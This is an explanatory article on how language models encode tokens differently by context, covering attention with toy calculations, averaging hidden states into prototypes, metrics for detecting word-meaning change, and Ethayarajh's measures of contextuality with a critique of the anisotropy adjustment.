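# Context-dependent representations in foundation models: how one input is encoded differently across states, and whether the variation can be extracted

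## What is a context-dependent representation?

A foundation model is a large neural network that learns general patterns from a very large body of data, such as text from the web, and can be adapted to many uses. It first splits its input into units and gives each unit a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. As the model computes, each unit's vector comes to depend on the surrounding units. In a language model, the word "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about fishing and another in a sentence about loans. Vectors that vary in this way are context-dependent representations. The model computes its output from them, so anyone who wants to understand or change that output through the model's internals has to work with them.

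### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The units of input are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and usually genes in a model of single cells. The *context* of a token is everything else in the input that can affect its vector, and an *instance* is one occurrence of a token in a particular context. A *state* is a condition that a context stands for or puts the model in, such as a topic, a role in a conversation, or a type of cell, and it often matters more than the exact wording of the context.

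A model processes its input through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one, usually of the same length. *Transformers*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives 12 to 96 or more layers as typical. A *hidden state* is the model's vector for one token at one layer. We write $h_l(w,c)$ for the hidden state of token $w$ in context $c$ at layer $l$, or $h(w,c)$ when the choice of layer doesn't matter.

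Layer 0 is a lookup table, so $h_0(w,c)$ is the same for every $c$, apart from any information the model adds about the token's position. From layer 1 onwards, the representation can depend on $c$.

An embedding is a vector that represents a token. A *static embedding* is one vector used for a token in every context. A *contextual embedding* is the hidden state of one instance of a token, so a token that occurs a thousand times in a text has a thousand contextual embeddings at every layer.

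### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

Static embeddings came first. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways of learning them, now called word2vec. One adjusts the vectors so that the average of the neighbours' vectors predicts the word in the middle, and the other so that the word predicts its neighbours. Both methods give similar vectors to words that occur among similar neighbours.

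Arithmetic on these vectors can recover relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of about 19,500 analogies. The version of their model that predicts a word's neighbours answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of the questions about grammar correctly, with synonyms counted as mistakes.

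A word's contexts shape its word2vec vector during training, but afterwards the vector is the same in every context. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with "bank", whose single vector has to blend the financial and riverside meanings or favour one of them. Some researchers have tried learning a separate vector for each sense, which is a partial remedy.

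ELMo, introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), replaced each word's fixed vector with one computed from the whole sentence. It ran two language models over the sentence, one predicting each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it, and joined their hidden states. With static vectors, the nearest neighbours of "play" include "playing", "games", "players" and "football", a mixture of verbs and nouns that leans towards sport. In the paper's selected examples, ELMo's vector for a baseball player's "spectacular play" is nearest to one from another sentence about skill on the field, while its vector for a Broadway play is nearest to one from a sentence about actors in a successful play. On a standard test of telling word senses apart, ELMo's vectors scored 69.0, modestly above the 65.9 scored by always picking the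 first sense in the dictionary.

ELMo used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Later in 2018, Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) produced contextual embeddings with a different architecture, the Transformer, which most large language models use today.

### Attention in a small calculation

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which moves information between tokens by an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted sum over the tokens in the context, including the token itself, and the layer adds this sum to the token's vector.

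Jurafsky and Martin teach attention with a simplified rule. The score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors (the products of their matching numbers, added up). The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, with bank = (1,1), river = (0,2) and money = (2,0). In the phrase "river bank", the score of "bank" with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and its score with "river" is 1×0 + 1×2 = 2. Equal scores give equal weights, so "bank" attends half to itself and half to its neighbour:

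$$\tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(0,2)=(0.5,\,1.5), \qquad (1,1)+(0.5,\,1.5)=(1.5,\,2.5).$$

Beside "money" the weights are again one half each, and the same steps give

$$\tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(2,0)=(1.5,\,0.5), \qquad (1,1)+(1.5,\,0.5)=(2.5,\,1.5).$$

So the token that entered as (1,1) in both phrases leaves as two different vectors, each pulled towards its neighbour.

A real model differs from this in several ways. Its vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it learns them in training. It also doesn't compare the vectors directly. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the weight, and the sum runs over the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

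$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores, and the softmax would put almost all the weight on one token. Each layer runs several of these computations, or *heads*, side by side (eight in the original model), so that one head can follow grammar while another follows, say, what a pronoun refers to.

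After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. This step is non-linear, so a shift added by attention doesn't pass through unchanged. Other steps rescale the vectors to keep them in a workable range. The model also has to add information about word order, since the toy rule would treat "river bank" and "bank river" alike. The next layer then repeats the procedure. By then, the vector for "river" already contains information from its own context, so "bank" receives that information as well.

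### Which words count as context

Most current language models process text from left to right. They learn by predicting the next token at every position, which would be pointless if the hidden state at that position could already draw on the next token. The model therefore masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. In the toy phrase "river bank", "bank" can draw on "river". Because "river" comes first, it can draw only on itself and becomes (0,4) whatever follows. Without the mask, "river" would give "bank" a weight of about 0.12, and the vector for "river" would move to roughly (0.12, 3.88).

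Because of the mask, a token's hidden state can't reflect the words that come after it. Jurafsky and Martin compare two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one ending "because it was too tired" and the other "because it was too wide". A human reader takes "it" to mean the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state of "it" is identical in both sentences at every layer, because everything up to that word is identical. Only the tokens from "tired" or "wide" onward can encode the difference.

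Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, traced the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI. They wrote a short paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for the institution and twice for the edge of a river, and broke each hidden state down into components that they found statistically and labelled by hand. All four instances were the same at the embedding layer, and later layers separated them. In "Maya stopped at the bank", the word already had strong financial components, although the paragraph mentions the cheque and the cash only later. The "grassy bank" where Maya sits, after a mention of the river, had components for water, place and posture. The last instance is in "a bank of earth holding the river in place", but its components included finance and investment. The words before it are about counters, accounts and vaults, and "earth" comes after it. The labels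 are only working descriptions, but the mask explains the pattern well. Anyone who sorts instances from such a model by the meaning a human reader would assign will find some vectors that seem to belong with the other meaning.

BERT has no such mask, so every token can draw on the text on both sides of it. That rules out next-word prediction as a training task, so BERT learns to fill in blanks instead. Training picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a special marker, and scores the model on recovering the originals. Devlin and colleagues built the smaller BERT to the same size as the first GPT, with a nearly identical architecture apart from the mask. It averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 75.1 for GPT. The two models also differ in their training task, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of seeing both sides. The drawback is that people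 don't generally use models like BERT to generate text, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*. In the notation, $c$ therefore means the whole surrounding text for BERT and only the preceding text for a GPT-style model.

### Comparing, reading and changing hidden states

*Cosine similarity* measures how far two vectors $a$ and $b$ point the same way, regardless of their lengths:

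$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the toy "bank", measured against the original vectors of its neighbours, it comes out like this:

| "bank" | Vector | Cosine with river | Cosine with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After, beside "river" | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.86 | 0.51 |
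| After, beside "money" | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The cosine similarity between the two contextual vectors for "bank" is 0.88. Whether that is high depends on the model, because in many models even unrelated tokens have vectors that point in similar directions.

A *direction* is a line in the vector space, and researchers suppose that a vector's position along it expresses a concept. In the toy space, the direction (−1,1) represents "river rather than money". A word's score on it is the second number minus the first, so "bank" scores 0 before attention, 1 beside "river" and −1 beside "money". Liu and Han found a similar financial direction in GPT-2 Small. The score on that direction stayed near zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. In a sentence about a bank, it rose at "bank" and stayed elevated around "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash", so it seems to follow the topic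 more than any single word.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. Peters and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech, and it was right 97.3% of the time on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.8% on its second. A good score shows that the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

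*Steering* tests more directly whether a model uses a representation, by adding a vector to its hidden states to change what it does. In the toy example, adding (−1,1) to the vector for "bank" beside "money" changes it from (2.5,1.5) to (1.5,2.5), which is exactly the vector for "bank" beside "river". In real models, the match is rarely this exact.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary, $h\approx b+\sum_i f_i d_i$. Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance, but training the dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

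### Two questions about h(w,c)

If $h(w,c)$ varies little with $c$, a static embedding loses little information. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked whether a model in effect picks from a short list of senses for each word or produces a new vector for every context. A summary for the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of "mouse", which could have one vector for the rodent and one for the device, or a different vector in every sentence.

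The toy model suggests that the part of $h(w,c)$ due to $c$ may be hard to isolate in a usable form. On its own, "bank" would become (2,2), so adding "river" shifts it by (−0.5, 0.5). Now add a word mud = (0,1), which on its own would become (0,2). Its score is 1 with itself and 2 with "river", so it gives "river" a weight of about 0.73 and ends up at (0, 2.73), a shift of (0, 0.73). The same neighbour shifts the two words by different amounts and in different directions, so subtracting a single "river" vector from both would not undo the shifts.

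## What is lost when representations are averaged over instances?

The simplest way to remove the effect of context is to average over it. A researcher collects many instances of a word, takes the hidden state of each one at a chosen layer, and keeps only the mean. This mean is the word's *prototype*:

$$\mu_w=\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i=1}^{n_w}h(w,c_i),$$

where $n_w$ is the number of instances. A prototype can serve as a static embedding, since there is one per word, and it is cheap to store and compare. It isn't the only option: Ethayarajh built static vectors from the first principal component of a word's contextual embeddings. But the mean is the usual choice, and biologists who average a gene's vectors over many cells make the same one.

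### Variance between words and within words

Take all the instances of all the words in a collection, $N$ in total, and call their overall mean $\mu$. The total variance is the average squared distance of an instance from $\mu$. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1N\sum_{w}\sum_{i}\|h(w,c_i)-\mu\|^2=\sum_w\frac{n_w}{N}\|\mu_w-\mu\|^2+\frac1N\sum_w\sum_i\|h(w,c_i)-\mu_w\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the variance between words, which depends only on where the prototypes lie. The second is the variance within words, the scatter of each word's instances around its own prototype. The cross term is zero because each word's deviations from its own mean sum to zero. Replacing every instance with its prototype therefore keeps the first term and removes the second.

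Averaging can give two words the same vector even if their instances never share a position. Suppose the vector for word A is (0,1) in every context, while the vector for word B is (2,1) in half of its uses and (−2,1) in the rest, as could happen if B had two unrelated senses. Both prototypes (the averaged vectors) are (0,1). If the two words are equally common, the variance between words is 0 and the variance within words is 2 (the average of 0 for A and 4 for B), so averaging removes all the variance. B's prototype also doesn't represent any actual use of B, since no instance of B lies at (0,1).

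The uses of real words are rarely split evenly. Suppose B is at (2,1) in 90% of its uses and at (−2,1) in 10%. The prototype is then (1.6,1), and its cosine similarity is 0.995 with the common use and −0.52 with the rare one. The variance within B is 1.44, down from 4 with an even split, but the squared distance between the prototype and the rare use has risen from 4 to almost 13. A low variance within a word therefore doesn't guarantee that the prototype represents all of its uses well, because most of the error falls on the rare ones.

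Storing each word's covariance (how its instances spread in each direction) along with its mean would distinguish A from B, but not B from a word whose uses form one continuous band with the same spread.

### Comparing a word with its own past

Research on lexical semantic change, the study of how word meanings shift over time, has tested averaging on real words. The task is to take a word's uses from two periods and score how much its meaning changed. Two scores dominate. Write $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the sets of contextual embeddings from the two periods, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for their means. The prototype distance (PRT) compares the means:

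$$\mathrm{PRT}=1-\cos(\mu_1,\mu_2).$$

The average pairwise distance (APD) compares every use in one period with every use in the other:

$$\mathrm{APD}=\frac{1}{|U_1||U_2|}\sum_{a\in U_1}\sum_{b\in U_2}\bigl(1-\cos(a,b)\bigr).$$

Suppose a word has A's pattern in the first period and B's even split in the second. The prototypes are identical, so PRT is 0 and does not detect the change. APD is about 0.55, because every pair consists of (0,1) and either (2,1) or (−2,1), and the cosine is 0.45 in both cases.

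Now suppose a word has B's pattern in both periods, so nothing has changed. PRT is correctly 0. APD is 0.8, because half of the pairs join two uses at the same position, with distance 0, and the other half join opposite uses, with cosine −0.6 and distance 1.6. APD therefore gives the stable word a higher score than the one that changed.

A little algebra explains why. Scale every vector to length 1, and let $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_2$ be the means of the scaled vectors in the two periods. The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, and the average dot product over all pairs equals the dot product of the means. Therefore

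$$\mathrm{APD}=1-\bar u_1\cdot\bar u_2=1-R_1R_2\cos(\bar u_1,\bar u_2),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the lengths of the two means. $R$ is 1 if all of a word's uses point the same way, and it shrinks as they scatter (it is 1 for A and 0.45 for B). APD therefore rises when the average direction moves, but it also rises when the uses are scattered, even if they always were. Although APD takes all the instances as input, its value depends on only one average per period. So keeping the instances isn't enough to avoid the costs of averaging. The measure also has to use the information that they add.

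### How people's judgements define change

*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) was the first large competition on this task, with 31 to 48 test words in each of four languages. For English, German and Swedish, native speakers rated pairs of uses from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings), and an algorithm used these ratings to group the uses into senses. For Latin, scholars compared uses with dictionary definitions. The official change score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between a word's sense proportions in the two periods, which is 0 when the proportions are the same and 1 when the periods have no sense in common.

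Under this definition, a word can change a lot without gaining or losing a sense. The two main senses of the German "Eintagsfliege" (literally a mayfly) went from 12 and 45 sampled uses to 85 and 6, and the word's score is 0.66. Prototypes are better suited to this kind of change than the first example suggests, because a mean moves when the proportions of the senses change. If B goes from an even split to 90/10, PRT rises from 0 to 0.47, while APD stays at 0.8.

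The competition evaluated each system by the rank correlation between its scores and the official ones. The best system used static vectors, trained separately on each period and then aligned, and averaged 0.527 over the four languages. The best system with contextual embeddings reached 0.374. Schlechtweg and colleagues suggest that the data put contextual models at a disadvantage because the organisers had reduced words to their dictionary forms and shuffled the sentences, which left little context. There was also no standard way to turn many vectors into one score.

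### Prototypes against pairwise distances

Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020), in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, compared the two scores directly. They entered the competition with PRT and averaged 0.370. Afterwards, they trained their ELMo models further on the competition's own texts and tried both measures. (Their version of PRT divides 1 by the cosine, which gives the same ranking as long as the cosines are positive.) The rank correlations were as follows:

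| Test set | PRT | APD |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.254 | 0.605 |
| German | 0.740 | 0.560 |
| Latin | 0.360 | −0.113 |
| Swedish | 0.252 | 0.569 |

The averages are almost equal, at 0.402 for PRT and 0.405 for APD, but neither measure is reliable for every language. BERT gave the same winners in all four languages. Picking the best combination of model and measure for each language raised the average to 0.618, above every competition entry, but this required knowing the answers in advance. Kutuzov and Giulianelli noticed, but could not explain, that APD did better where most words had changed little and a few had changed a lot, while PRT did better where the official scores were spread more evenly.

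The test sets may favour APD. In English, German and Swedish, the official change scores correlate at 0.72 to 0.75 with a word's number of senses, compared with 0.31 in Latin. Since APD rises with scatter, it could rank words fairly well just by giving higher scores to those with many senses. That would be consistent with its failure on Latin, but it wouldn't explain why APD was outperformed on German.

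In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) averaged the two scores. Over five test sets (the original four and an older English one), the combination scored 0.433 with ELMo, against 0.386 for PRT alone and 0.389 for APD alone. They then scored 690 English words across five decades of American texts (1960s to 2000s). The words came from the two English test sets and a random sample of fairly common words. None of the ten highest combined scores belonged to a clear case of a word gaining or losing a sense.

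The two measures also failed in different ways when Kutuzov and colleagues ranked the words by each one separately. Nine of APD's top ten were words whose meaning always depends heavily on context, such as "progressive" and "designate". The combined score for "progressive" was between 0.778 and 0.782 for every pair of neighbouring decades, and its uses from all five decades were mixed evenly together. This makes it a real example of word B's pattern, in which uses are scattered in every period but stable over time. Seven of PRT's top ten were words used in an unusual way in the texts of one decade, often as a name. "Banish" scored highly in the 1990s because the texts included most of a 1996 novel with a character called Banish, and a large number of unusual uses shifts the mean whatever their cause.

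In a plot of the contextual embeddings of "cell", a new group of points appears in the 2000s, and the sentences they come from are almost all about mobile phones. This new sense is not apparent from the word's combined change score for that decade, which was 0.695, slightly below the average for all words and decades.

Kutuzov and colleagues propose, but did not test, a check that splits a word's uses from a single period at random and measures the difference between the halves. If that difference is as large as the one between periods, the word's uses are probably just scattered. For the stable word with B's pattern, large random halves would give an APD of about 0.8, the same as between the periods, so the check would indicate scatter rather than change.

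The broadest comparison is *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (Periti and Tahmasebi, 2024). It tested four models under the same conditions on test sets in eight languages and averaged the correlations, giving larger test sets more weight. APD, which compares individual instances, scored higher than PRT, which compares averaged vectors (prototypes), with BERT (0.449 to 0.406) and with XL-LEXEME (0.751 to 0.693), a multilingual model fine-tuned to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. PRT scored higher with two general multilingual models, multilingual BERT (0.395 to 0.371) and XLM-R (0.381 to 0.316). Periti and Tahmasebi conclude that APD is the best measure overall, but the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of measure. XL-LEXEME's prototypes did much better than BERT's full sets of instances, so even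 averaged vectors are informative if the model separates meanings well.

### Matching each use to its nearest counterpart

*Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) proposes two measures that, unlike APD, match individual uses across periods. The average minimum distance (AMD) takes the distance from each use to the most similar use in the other period, averages these distances separately for each period, then averages the two results. The symmetric version (SAMD) takes equally many uses from both periods, pairs them one-to-one, closest first, and averages the distances within the pairs.

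All four measures can be compared on the two-word example. If each position counts as a separate sense, the official definition of change gives the scores in the second column.

| What happens to the word | Official definition | PRT | APD | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pattern, then B's | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B's pattern in both periods | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B goes from 50/50 to 90/10 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |

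AMD and SAMD correctly show no change for the stable word, because every use has an exact match in the other period. AMD misses the change in proportions because every use still has a match, even when nine uses share the same nearest neighbour. SAMD detects this change because some uses are left without a similar partner. None of the four measures ranks the three cases in the official order.

On real data, the new measures do moderately better. With XL-LEXEME, SAMD scored highest, averaging 0.694 over the test sets after principal component analysis (PCA) reduced each vector to a few numbers that preserve most of the variation. On the full vectors, APD averaged 0.635 and PRT averaged 0.643. Without PCA, general multilingual models scored about 0.40 with AMD and SAMD, and about 0.35 with the older measures.

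Goworek and Dubossarsky also report that PRT's correlations fall almost to zero after PCA, and describe the new measures as more robust. This failure is weak evidence against prototypes, because it probably results from how PCA was applied. PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean of the data, and they applied it to each word's uses from both periods together. Once the joint mean is zero, the two prototypes must point in opposite directions, so PRT equals 2 for every word and can't rank them. The results on full vectors are a fairer guide, and they show a smaller gap between PRT and the new measures.

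AMD's two directions can also be read separately. If earlier uses have no close match later, the word has probably lost a sense, as "plane" did when uses about a woodworking tool gave way to air travel. If later uses have no close match earlier, the word has probably gained a sense, as "record" did. A single prototype per period can't make this distinction. But the test words came from curated lists, so it remains open whether AMD would avoid false alarms like "banish" in a whole vocabulary, since a character's name also has no close match in other decades.

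### When one vector per word is enough

Averaging helps if context is a nuisance. The hidden state of a single instance depends on the sentence it came from. Averaging $n$ randomly chosen instances reduces this variation, so the expected squared distance between their mean and the true prototype is the variance within the word divided by $n$. For word B with an even split, that is 4 for one instance and 0.08 for fifty.

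*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compares how well three kinds of word vector predict 58 features of words. Most of the features are ratings and results from experiments with people, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is and how quickly people recognise it. For each word, in ten language models, Tikhomirova and Wulff took one vector from the word on its own, one from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and one averaged over 50 sentences from the web. They trained a linear probe on each kind and measured how much better it predicted the real features than randomly shuffled ones.

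Averaged vectors performed best, the question came second, and the word on its own was clearly last. The question and the average both supply context, and using them instead of the bare word raised the share of variance explained by about 0.11 at the median, with gains on every feature. The further gain from averaging was consistent but small, and Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that it justifies running a model on 50 sentences per word. The test was also well suited to prototypes. Each word has a single value for concreteness, for example, so distinguishing the word's uses would not help a probe.

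Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, reached a result less favourable to averaging when they used a different standard, the models' own behaviour. They asked eight models to pick, from 16 candidates, the two words most related to a given noun, and repeated this until each of 5,000 nouns had appeared with all the others. They treated nouns with similar patterns of choices as similar, and correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities between hidden states. The average correlation was 0.35 for vectors averaged over 50 sentences, 0.43 for vectors from the question about meaning, and 0.46 for vectors from the instructions for either of two word-association tasks.

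They suggest that averaging over natural sentences dilutes the signal about the word itself by mixing senses and topics. The prompts also resemble the behavioural task more closely than web sentences do, which could explain part of the gap. This resemblance can't easily explain the whole gap, because the averaged vectors also matched an independent set of static embeddings less well (0.15 against 0.21).

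The two studies averaged vectors in almost the same way, so their results probably differ because they evaluated those vectors differently. A trained probe can give weight to the useful directions in a vector and ignore the rest, whereas cosine similarity treats all directions alike, including any in which the average still reflects the particular sentences the word appeared in. Averaged vectors can therefore be useful for predicting a word's general properties even when their cosine similarities are a poor guide to which words the model treats as similar.

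### Averaging over the tokens of one passage

Many systems for searching and comparing texts also average hidden states, but over all the tokens in one passage. Although the formula looks the same, the effect is nearly the opposite. A prototype averages one word's hidden states across different contexts, which preserves what the contexts have in common and weakens what is particular to each. Averaging over a passage combines different words in roughly the same context, so individual words contribute less to the result than what their hidden states share, including the effect of the passage itself.

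This average can still lose information. If A and B were two passages and their vectors represented tokens, the passages would get the same embedding despite their different spreads. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured how often something like this happens. For two texts, they calculate $(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$, where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the means and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the covariances, both scaled from 0 to 1. The result is high when the means are close but the spreads differ.

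Over about half a million pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT fine-tuned to give related texts similar embeddings and unrelated texts different ones. Seven of the eight fine-tuned models had lower values than the models they came from. In GTE-base, the tokens of a text lie close to their mean, so averaging discards little spread. Hara and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because the fine-tuning scores only the mean, which rewards the model for putting the useful information there. The low loss is therefore mainly a result of training and can't be assumed for models that weren't trained for averaging.

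Left-to-right models bring a further difficulty because their mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the hidden states of a passage's first tokens reflect almost none of it. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) avoided this by averaging the hidden states of tokens the model had written itself. They gave Qwen3-14B, a left-to-right model, 1,024 image captions, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and had it write 128 tokens about each one.

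One test compared these averages with vectors from a separate vision model that had processed the captioned images. The alignment score is high if captions with similar vectors belong to images with similar vectors. It was 0.410 for the average over generated tokens, higher than for any single token. For the average over the caption and its instruction, it was 0.184, no better than for single tokens near the end of the prompt. The averaged vectors from generated text also did better at retrieving, ranking and clustering texts. Averaging doesn't explain all of this gain, because single generated tokens already scored higher than prompt tokens. This method also requires the model to generate text for every embedding.

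Wang and colleagues argue that the tokens carry complementary information about the scene. Averages that mixed the beginning, middle and end of a text scored higher on alignment than any of the three parts, and mixing three separately generated texts about the same caption also raised the score. To check whether averaging raises alignment only by smoothing out noise, they compared the average with randomly perturbed copies of itself. The average scored higher than the copies when captions and images were correctly paired, but not after they shuffled the pairs.

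When Qwen3 processed texts written by a weaker model, OLMo3, averaging over more tokens first raised and then lowered the alignment of the averaged representations. Wang and colleagues suspect that the alignment fell because later parts of these texts conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. In one text, OLMo3 placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Canada.

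## How much of a token's representation depends on context?

In 2019, Ethayarajh proposed three measures of how much a word's vectors change across contexts. Researchers still use them, but later work has weakened some of the conclusions first drawn from them, mainly because a few unusual dimensions can distort cosine similarity.

### Three measures of context dependence

*Self-similarity* is the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different contexts. For a word $w$ with $n$ instances,

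$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\bigl(h(w,c_i),h(w,c_j)\bigr).$$

A word's self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different contexts. It is 1 if context has no effect, and it falls as the vectors' directions spread out. In the toy model of attention, "bank" has the vector (2,2) on its own, (1.5,2.5) beside "river" and (2.5,1.5) beside "money". The cosine similarity is 0.97 between the vector for "bank" on its own and each of the other two, and 0.88 between the "river" and "money" versions. The self-similarity of "bank" is therefore (0.97 + 0.97 + 0.88)/3 = 0.94.

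*Intra-sentence similarity* compares the words of one sentence. If $h_1,\dots,h_m$ are their hidden states and $\bar h$ is the mean,

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\bar h,h_i).$$

When self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, context makes the representations of words in the same sentence more alike. When both are low, a word's representation changes with context but stays distinct from those of its neighbours. In the toy phrase "river bank", without the mask, attention raises intra-sentence similarity from 0.92 to 0.97 because it moves each word's representation towards the other's.

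*Maximum explainable variance* (MEV) asks how well one direction can account for all of a word's vectors. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots$. Then

$$\mathrm{MEV}(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

Ethayarajh treats the MEV as an upper limit on how well a static embedding could replace the contextual ones. For the three "bank" vectors, the squared singular values are 24 and 1, so the MEV is 24/25, or 0.96.

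### Adjusting for anisotropy

*Anisotropy* is the tendency of word vectors to point in similar directions even when the words are unrelated. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. The average is 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and close to 1 if they all lie in a narrow cone.

Anisotropy changes what a given self-similarity means. If random words score about 0, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that context hardly affects the word. If random words already score 0.99, the same 0.95 means strong context effects, because the word's own instances are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore calculates a baseline $B$ for each layer, the average cosine similarity between random words, and subtracts it:

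$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*(w)=\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)-B.$$

Intra-sentence similarity is adjusted in the same way. For MEV, the baseline is the share of variance that the first principal component explains in a random sample of words.

### What the 2019 study found

Ethayarajh applied the measures to ELMo, GPT-2 and the smaller version of BERT. The sentences came from the 2012 to 2016 SemEval tests of sentence similarity, in which the same words recur in different sentences. The analysis left out words that appeared in fewer than five distinct contexts.

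Every layer except ELMo's input layer was anisotropic, meaning that even randomly chosen words had similar representations. In GPT-2, the average similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. After adjustment for this baseline, self-similarity, the average similarity between a word's representations in different contexts, fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, and GPT-2's last layer looked almost maximally context-dependent.

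Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they have few distinct senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation in a word's vectors depends more on the variety of contexts it appears in than on how many meanings it has.

The models also seemed to contextualize words in different ways. In ELMo, the representations of words in the same sentence became more similar in higher layers. In BERT, they became less similar but stayed more similar than those of random words. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than those of random words in most layers.

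In every layer of every model, the first principal component explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors on average, after adjustment. It could still make a useful static embedding. The component from BERT's first layer beat GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings, on seven of nine benchmarks of word similarity, analogies and categories, while the one from GPT-2's last layer beat GloVe on only one.

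### Can the 5% be read as a share of variance?

According to the summary for the Stanford AI Lab, a static embedding would account for 100% of the variance if context had no effect, but the observed figure is under 5%. The adjustment for anisotropy appears in a footnote.

But the adjusted figure subtracts a percentage of the variance in a random assortment of words from a percentage of one word's variance, so it isn't a share of either. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first component explained around 30% of a word's variance before adjustment. Subtracting a baseline of, say, 27% would leave 3 percentage points. Ethayarajh notes that many words fall below the baseline, so the difference can be negative. A word whose vector never changed would score 100% minus the baseline, rather than 100%.

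For ELMo and BERT, the average MEV was under 5% even before adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. When a word's vectors have equal lengths, its MEV is at least as high as its self-similarity, because the direction of their mean alone accounts for at least that much. Ethayarajh found that instances of the same word are more alike than random words are. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) later put the similarity of random tokens at 0.33 or more in layers 5 to 12 of BERT. The formula should therefore give BERT an MEV of about a third or more in those layers.

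The likeliest explanation is that the calculation measured variance around each word's mean, as principal component analysis normally does. For the three "bank" vectors, this choice makes all the difference:

| Calculation | First component | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean left in, as in the formula | (1, 1), the average "bank" | 0.96 |
| Mean subtracted first | (−1, 1), river against money | 1 |
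| Component found with the mean left in, but variance counted around the mean | (1, 1), the average "bank" | 0 |

Only the formula as written measures how well a static vector could replace the three. Subtracting the mean first removes the very thing that a static embedding would capture, and the result then shows whether context moves the word along a single line. The mixed calculation in the last row would explain both of the 2019 results, the tiny percentages and the components that still made good word vectors, but that is a guess. In any case, the 5% figure doesn't mean that context accounts for the other 95%. (It may still be evidence on whether a word's uses fall into a few senses.)

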